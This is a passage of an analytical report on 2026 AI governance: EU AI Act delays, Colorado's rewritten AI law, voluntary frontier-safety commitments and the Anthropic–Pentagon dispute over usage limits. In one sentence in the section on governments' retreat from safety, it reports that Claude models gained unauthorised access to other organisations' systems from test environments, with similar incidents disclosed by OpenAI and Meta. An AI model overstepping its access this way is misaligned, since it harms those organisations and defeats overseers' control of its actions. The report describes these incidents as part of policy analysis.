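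| Sensitive data for finding bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All providers and deployers, if necessary | All providers and deployers, if strictly necessary |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
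| AI in machinery | Act applies directly | Act applies directly | Machinery law applies instead |

Parliament and Council softened several of the proposed cuts, including the one to registration. The registration rule covers systems that are used in a high-risk area but that the provider considers exempt, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, so a public register helps outsiders check it. The adopted law keeps the register but no longer requires a summary of the provider's reasons. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will see only which exemption the provider relied on.

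Unlike the other duties, the literacy duty had already applied since February 2025 when the new law weakened it. The Commission had wanted to relieve companies of it altogether.

The final text lets more companies handle sensitive data, such as records of health or ethnicity, but only to detect and correct bias, and they must delete the data afterwards. It also restores the word "strictly" and limits the new permission to biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination.

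The proposal did not include the two new bans. One covers AI that produces realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, including "nudification" apps. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider can break either ban without intending the system to be used this way, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer, who uses the system professionally, breaks either ban only by using the system to produce such material.

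Negotiators also added ways to loosen the Act. They moved machinery out of its direct scope, although the Commission must add consistent protections to machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be replaced by equivalent rules in product safety law. A negotiating table of 8 May 2026, which European Parliament and Council staff also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains this power only in the column for the final deal. A non-regression rule bars the Commission from using the power to reduce the "overall level of protection", but the word "overall" could still let it offset a loss on one point with a gain on another.

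### Did the proposal serve as an anchor?

The start dates are the best evidence that it did, because the adopted dates are the latest ones the Commission had proposed. The adopted law is also weaker than the proposal in one respect. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, the proposal would have required the hiring software to comply from 1 August. The adopted law gives the company until December, however early the standards arrive.

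But negotiators had a practical reason to prefer fixed dates. In December 2025, William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) warned that nobody knew when the Commission would make its decision, and advised clients to keep preparing. Once negotiators wanted certainty, the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal were the obvious dates to use. Any earlier date would have risked another delay if the standards were late again.

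The other terms are weaker evidence of anchoring. Registration, literacy and content marking ended up between the 2024 text and the proposal, as they might in any compromise. The bans and the machinery exemption were not in the proposal. The proposal therefore seems to have influenced which articles the negotiators reopened more than what they agreed on. A stronger test would be whether they seriously discussed start dates that the Commission had not suggested.

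The default outcome probably mattered more. Without a deal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A member who supported the duties but thought an August start unworkable faced a fallback that was too strict, which in Romer and Rosenthal's model favours a weaker text. But companies also needed a deal, which gave members who wanted the new bans some leverage. The talks still overran. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the failure to agree in late April to a dispute over which products the Act should cover.

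### The arguments over delay

The Commission argued mainly that companies lacked the means to comply. Technical standards turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet those requirements. The standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess some systems before sale were all behind schedule. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, added that the approaching deadline was distorting the debate and that legislators needed time to examine whether the Act worked in practice.

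The argument for postponing the law is strongest for products that need an outside assessment, because manufacturers cannot get one until there is a body to carry it out. It is weaker for companies that assess their own systems, which could have interpreted the requirements without standards, though at greater cost and legal risk. Public authorities and standards bodies also caused the delay that then justified the postponement.

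EDRi opposed the change, according to Compliance Kit's guide *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), which also lists the critics' objections. The critics argued that discrimination in hiring and policing would remain under-regulated for another 16 months, and that companies that had prepared early would be treated no better than those that had waited. General laws on discrimination and data protection still apply in the meantime, but they do not require a company to test a hiring system before selling it.

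The 16-month delay could also permanently exempt some systems from the high-risk duties. These duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. If the company launches its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting them. Under the 2024 dates, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Frequent updates may still bring many such systems under the Act, and those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

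The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Parliament and Council then chose different options for registration, literacy and start dates.

More changes may come from the Commission's decisions on product rules and from a broader Digital Omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity, which was still in the legislative process in July 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE had wanted the pause partly to make room for deeper changes to the AI Act itself.

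### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado went much further. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or insurance. Polis had concerns even then and asked legislators to revise the law before it took effect, according to the National Law Review (2026). Legislators first delayed the start from February to June 30, 2026.

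On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge was pending, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

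The table summarizes the old law's duties using Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), among other sources. The new law's duties come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Term | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
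| Risk management and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| After an unfavorable decision | Reasons and a chance to correct data | An explanation within 30 days and a chance to correct data |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can override the decision |

Colorado's 2024 law would have required a large Denver landlord who uses software to score rental applicants to look for discrimination before the software turned anyone away. Under the 2026 law, a rejected applicant can find out what role the software played, correct false data and ask for a review. That helps people who suspect an error, but an applicant seldom has the data to see that the software rejects one group more often than another.

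The human review rule is now stricter in that the reviewer must consider the original evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. It is also weaker, because a company can refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

Pressure from outside the legislature clearly contributed to the rewrite. Before the court order, supporters of the 2024 law could reject a weaker bill and wait for June 30. Afterwards, waiting might have left them with a law that nobody could enforce. But the order cannot fully explain the rewrite, because Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and critics who feared high costs. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)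 also points to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and to the EU's delay. The EU deal came on May 7, after legislators had introduced the bill, so it can hardly have prompted the rewrite.

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

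### Correction in Brussels, reversal in Denver

One revision is too few to show drift in the EU. The delay is mostly a correction, because legislators named a specific obstacle, the missing standards, and left most of the high-risk duties intact. The weaker literacy duty and the machinery exemption go beyond a correction, since the missing standards don't explain them. The end of 2027 will be a better test. If the standards are ready and the duties start on time, the case that the delay was a correction will be strong. It would be drift if legislators had the standards but postponed the duties again, and defended the new date as only a little later than December 2027.

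Colorado openly reversed its approach to preventing discrimination. Polis's early doubts suggest that the reversal corrected a mistake, but the 2026 law does not replace the duty of care with a more workable one. Legislators also had no experience with the original duties to cite, because no company had ever had to comply with them. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws. Drafts and records of private negotiations might show whether he came to think the original duties were unworkable or settled for what he could get.

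### The new laws against the earlier texts

Comparing the amended EU Act with its previous version is the same as comparing it with the first, because both are the 2024 text. Colorado only postponed its 2024 law before replacing it, so comparing the replacement with the previous version or the first gives different results only for the start date.

| Term | Result |
|---|---|
| EU: start of high-risk duties | Weaker: 16 months later for stand-alone systems and 12 for products |
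| EU: registration and AI literacy | Weaker, but stronger than the Commission proposed |
| EU: sensitive data | Mixed: more companies may use it, but only to find and correct bias |
| EU: prohibited practices | Stronger: two new bans |
| Colorado: start | Weaker: six months later than the previous date and eleven months later than the first |
| Colorado: preventing discrimination | Weaker: no duty of care, risk programme or impact assessment |
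| Colorado: notice and explanation | Largely kept |
| Colorado: human review | Mixed: a stricter definition, but an exception for cost |

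## Voluntary AI commitments from Bletchley and the White House to 2026

The EU and Colorado could drop duties from their AI laws only by passing new legislation. A voluntary commitment can disappear with less public notice, because drafters can omit it from the next text without a vote. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have written two series of voluntary commitments, one at international summits and the other in Washington.

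### Five summit texts

| Text | Severe risks | Tests before release | Thresholds or deadlines | Outside checks | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Catastrophic harm, including through biotechnology, cyberattacks and loss of control | A responsibility of developers | None | Governments to develop testing tools | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
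| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Yes | Thresholds for intolerable risk, and frameworks due by February 2025 | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" | 16 companies at first |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | None | None | None | None | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | None | None | None | None | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China |
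| Paris Call (November 2026) | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | No specific duty | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | 6 to 9 countries, 9 or 10 companies |

Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted. They warned of catastrophic harm and said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but imposed no binding requirements on them.

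Six months later, at the summit in Seoul, companies made the most specific promises in the series. The Next Web (2024) reported that they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks and to plan how they would handle a model that exceeded them. The British technology secretary, quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise by changing them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris.

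Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, said the company commitments set "a precedent for global standards", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (February 2025) contains no thresholds from companies or governments. In it, participants commend the two earlier summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, a verb diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The only specific danger they promise to keep addressing in the paragraph on trust and safety is the risk to "information integrity".

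The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the Paris summit's agenda lacked the safety commitments of previous summits, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) contrasted the summit's vague statement with the specific testing promises companies made at Bletchley and Seoul.

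The change began with the host. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and that France moved the summit's focus from safety to AI adoption. A host usually prepares the first draft of a summit text, so the starting point can change with the host even if no other government has changed its mind.

The New Delhi declaration continued in the same direction, emphasising access to AI and voluntary, industry-led measures. Companies made separate promises there, but these concerned tests in more languages and statistics on how people use AI. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by GPD, a civil society group that attended, criticises the programme for covering virtually every AI topic and being too fragmented to build a coalition around any of them.

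### What the Paris Call restored

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November 2026, and this time the text dealt mainly with dangers. The signatories of the Paris Call committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, focusing on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

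Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Seoul company commitments with helping to lay the groundwork. It does not mention Bletchley, the 2025 Paris statement or New Delhi. It also does not repeat the central Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high. A shutdown mechanism gives a company the means to stop but does not establish when it must do so, which the Seoul promise addressed.

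A more demanding proposal already existed. Seven weeks earlier, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had called for mandatory testing before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also suggested an international body to convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands supported that call and then signed the Paris Call, in which developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

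Those four governments accepted weaker wording seven weeks after asking for mandatory testing, but they did not abandon a stated limit, because they had not said they would refuse anything less. The parties had also changed. In September the governments were making demands of companies that did not have to agree, whereas in November they needed the companies' signatures. The wording seems to have been weakened to get those signatures, although only the drafts could confirm it.

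The Paris Call also commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could become its strongest clause, but only where such standards exist. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak to be effective. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, only five signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

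Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch copy, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Governments could still join after the meeting, which may explain the added countries. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that all three had attended, so someone may instead have confused attendance with signature.

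A more important difference is that the Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy leaves it out. Anyone who wants to use the Paris Call as a baseline will first have to decide which version the parties agreed to.

### From eight commitments to four layers

The American series began in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. They also promised to protect model weights from theft, reward people who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and publish their models' capabilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September,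 according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki, and Apple joined the following year.

The commitments had no deadlines or risk thresholds, but the companies stated that they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Nobody has formally ended them, so they should still apply.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company is to have:

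1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, for instance for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

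The drafters seem to have drawn more on corporate auditing than on the 2023 list. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that banks and public companies already rely on independent testing of this kind. The second and fourth layers had no equivalent in 2023, and the third demands more than outside testing of a model, because an auditor must also judge whether the company's controls work.

But much of the 2023 list is missing from the four layers. They do not cover the theft of model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, the marking of AI-generated content or public reports on what models can do. They mention monitoring during training and deployment but do not explicitly promise testing before release. The passages The Tribune quotes, which make up most of the one-page document, do not mention the 2023 commitments. Five of the signatories could therefore comply with the whole Accord while neglecting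 2023 promises they have never withdrawn.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, calls the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. He objects that the companies only "believe" they "should" implement the four layers, so nobody could prove they had broken the commitment. This is a fair criticism of that sentence, though the document ends by describing each company as "committed to doing this". It is harder to answer his argument that an unenforceable promise does not make it any more profitable to spend money on safety instead of on more capable models.

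Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the EU data agreements, might enforce these commitments too. But the president who signed the Accord can now dismiss the agency's commissioners at will.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold a meeting of the board committees by then, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

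These dates make the promises easier to check, because they set a day, January 1, by which a company must have an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to measure the controls against.

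### Government testing under three arrangements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) counts the renaming as part of a wider retreat. Yet in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models with the centre before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

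A third arrangement followed from an executive order of June 2, 2026. In August, leading companies accepted a voluntary framework for government review, but the public could not read it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The best available description comes from a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), which reports that companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release and that the framework includes a classified threshold.

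In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Secrecy may be justified for the threshold, since a precise description of dangerous capabilities could help people who want to misuse them, but it is harder to justify for the rest. If the August text stays secret, nobody outside the government and the companies will be able to tell whether its successor is weaker.

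Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). All three testing arrangements are voluntary, so none of them replaces that requirement.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

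The study measured what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have good weight security that it prefers not to describe. Some of the 16 companies also build few advanced models of their own, so parts of the rubric suit them poorly. Still, companies offered the least evidence for their promise to secure weights, and that promise is among those missing from the 2026 Accord. The new auditors will presumably examine weight security only if a company includes it among its controls.

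The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. MLex reported from the Paris summit that company responses to earlier international commitments were proving patchy. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

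Those criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. But one of the most common gaps was in the central Seoul commitment. Companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Anthropic then dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. Neither study has scored later conduct, so the scores cannot show whether companies have become better or worse at keeping their promises.

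### Did governments retreat from safety?

Kraus presents the fullest case that voluntary AI commitments drifted toward weaker safeguards. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct that covered testing for biological threats, but its leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A pledge to protect elections, which AI companies had signed at the Munich Security Conference, expired at the end of 2024, and the conference made no effort to replace it.

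The lapsed pledge is better evidence than the names because a safeguard ended. Counting words can also mislead in the other direction. The United States and the UK both refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, but for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, whereas the British government objected that the statement did too little on national security and global governance.

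Changes of government explain some of the retreat. Trump campaigned against Biden's order and revoked it at once, which was an open reversal. Kraus argues that other governments then hesitated to push for policies the Trump administration disliked. But he also shows that Trump cannot be the whole explanation, because France had changed its position earlier. In late 2023, with Macron already in office, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models, about 18 months after proposing such rules itself. Kraus links the change to Mistral AI, a French company that had raised €105 million that June.

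Gradual erosion is a weaker explanation, because risk thresholds disappeared in one step between Seoul, where they were central, and the Paris statement nine months later. Safeguards then partly recovered under the same leaders. Macron hosted both the 2025 summit and the meeting that produced the Paris Call, and Trump signed the Accord after revoking Biden's order.

New evidence probably contributed to the recovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, before the Accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The Accord's first layer covers this problem, which looks like learning from experience, although the companies' leaders had also been calling publicly for a slowdown.

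Some companies have gone further than either series requires. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

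Placing evaluators inside the company improves on the outside testing of 2023 because they can notice problems that nobody thought to include in a report. But no shared agreement protects this practice. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, an AI company could presumably stop inviting its evaluators.

### The latest texts against the earlier ones

The table also includes Seoul, where companies promised to set thresholds. Neither Bletchley nor New Delhi set any, so comparing the Paris Call only with the previous text and the first would miss the largest loss in the summit series.

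| Term | Compared with New Delhi (2026) | Compared with Seoul (2024) | Compared with Bletchley (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Stronger: specific dangers listed | Stronger: a shared list | Similar |
| Testing before release | Stronger: a general duty to support evaluation | Weaker: no specific duty | Mixed: companies sign, but the duty is general |
| Thresholds | None in either | Weaker: no promise to withhold a model | None in either |
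| Outside checks | Stronger | Slightly stronger, though still "where appropriate" | Stronger |
| Signers | Far fewer countries | Fewer companies, but governments too | Far fewer countries, without the US or China |

The Accord is only the second set of company commitments in the American series, so the 2023 text is both the first set and the one before it. Government testing forms a separate series.

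| Term | Result |
|---|---|
| Accord: outside checks | Stronger than in 2023: auditors and board committees |
| Accord: deadlines | Stronger: dates for most steps, but none for finishing an audit |
| Accord: testing before release | Weaker: monitoring, without an explicit promise to test first |
| Accord: weight security, public reports, content marking | Weaker: missing from the four layers, though nobody has withdrawn the 2023 promises |
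| Government testing: companies covered | Stronger than in 2024: more developers take part |
| Government testing: openness | Weaker: the August 2026 framework is confidential |
| Legal duty to share test results | Gone since January 2025 |

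## Military contracts for AI models: the dispute over permitted uses

Voluntary commitments restrict AI companies, and contracts can also restrict their customers. In late 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began asking AI suppliers to allow every lawful military use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits on use, and the government retaliated.

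### How a usage policy becomes a safeguard

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Once the policy is part of a signed contract, the customer can later ask to renegotiate any of these restrictions, just as it can with the price.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy for Claude than it gave other customers. By January 2026, the military policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

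For commercial customers, Anthropic helps enforce the policy with software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes. On Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the software only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. The court called the military policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly observe how the Pentagon used the model. A journalist later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The two bans gave Anthropic grounds to object if the Pentagon broke them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to find out if that happened.

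### From the 2025 awards to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The military was already using Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks.

That autumn the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare. In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, Defense One (2026) reported.

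Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

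Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the first threat labeled Claude a danger to national security, while the second labeled it essential to national security. He refused to drop either ban and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside their military work. The formal letter that followed was narrower and, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

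### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation and had written "we are very close here", which does not suggest that it feared sabotage. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

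On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It held that a supplier can be a risk under this law even if its intentions are good. The dissenting judge argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

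The dissent is more persuasive on this point. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, so similar reasoning could apply to any supplier that openly insists on a limit.

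The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar other federal agencies from using it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

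The government still has some dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted that officials were discussing work with the company on its Mythos model, and Anthropic signed the White House Accord four days after losing the appeal.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" clause before OpenAI did and removed some restrictions built into their models, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI accepted the clause for GenAI.mil in February but supplied the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which has its usual refusals.

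OpenAI signed a separate agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and expanded it on March 2. The table compares the known terms with Anthropic's.

| Supplier | General permission | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Military usage policy | Contractual ban on mass surveillance | Contractual ban |
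| OpenAI, classified work | "all lawful purposes" | Ban on intentional surveillance | Ban only where law or policy requires human control |
| Google, classified work | "lawful operational use" | Not published | Not published |
| xAI, classified work | "lawful operational use" | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI's weapons clause mainly refers to existing law and policy, so it adds little to what the military must do anyway. A contractual ban could also prohibit uses that the law allows. The clause bars the military from using OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter that also asked Hegseth for the full contracts (Warren, 2026). A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment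 over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change it.

OpenAI says the contract keeps today's rules in force even if the government later changes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines this claim, which the published wording supports only in part. The requirement to test autonomous systems cites the 2023 version of the directive, but the clause on human control gives no date, so a later, looser policy might weaken it.

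The surveillance wording added in March is stronger. It states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and extends this to commercially acquired personal data. The government can often buy such data legally, so this looks like a real contractual ban. But the same sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials call incidental.

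OpenAI argues that its agreement protects better than Anthropic's because it does not rely on wording alone. The company runs the models on cloud servers, controls its own safety software and involves staff with security clearances. These measures are better than a ban with no way for the supplier to check compliance. OpenAI adds that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself. Keeping the models in the cloud limits that use, but they could still help choose targets before a weapon is launched.

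Outsiders cannot verify how much freedom OpenAI has to refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this wording was in a draft and that it rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. The text of the corresponding section in the February 27 agreement is entirely redacted.

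The public has even less information about the agreements with Google and xAI. On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, including Google, xAI and OpenAI, but published only the general permission.

### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. Employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to analyse drone footage. The list included technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue other work with the military, such as cybersecurity.

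Google withdrew this stated limit in February 2025. In a company blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer listed forbidden applications.

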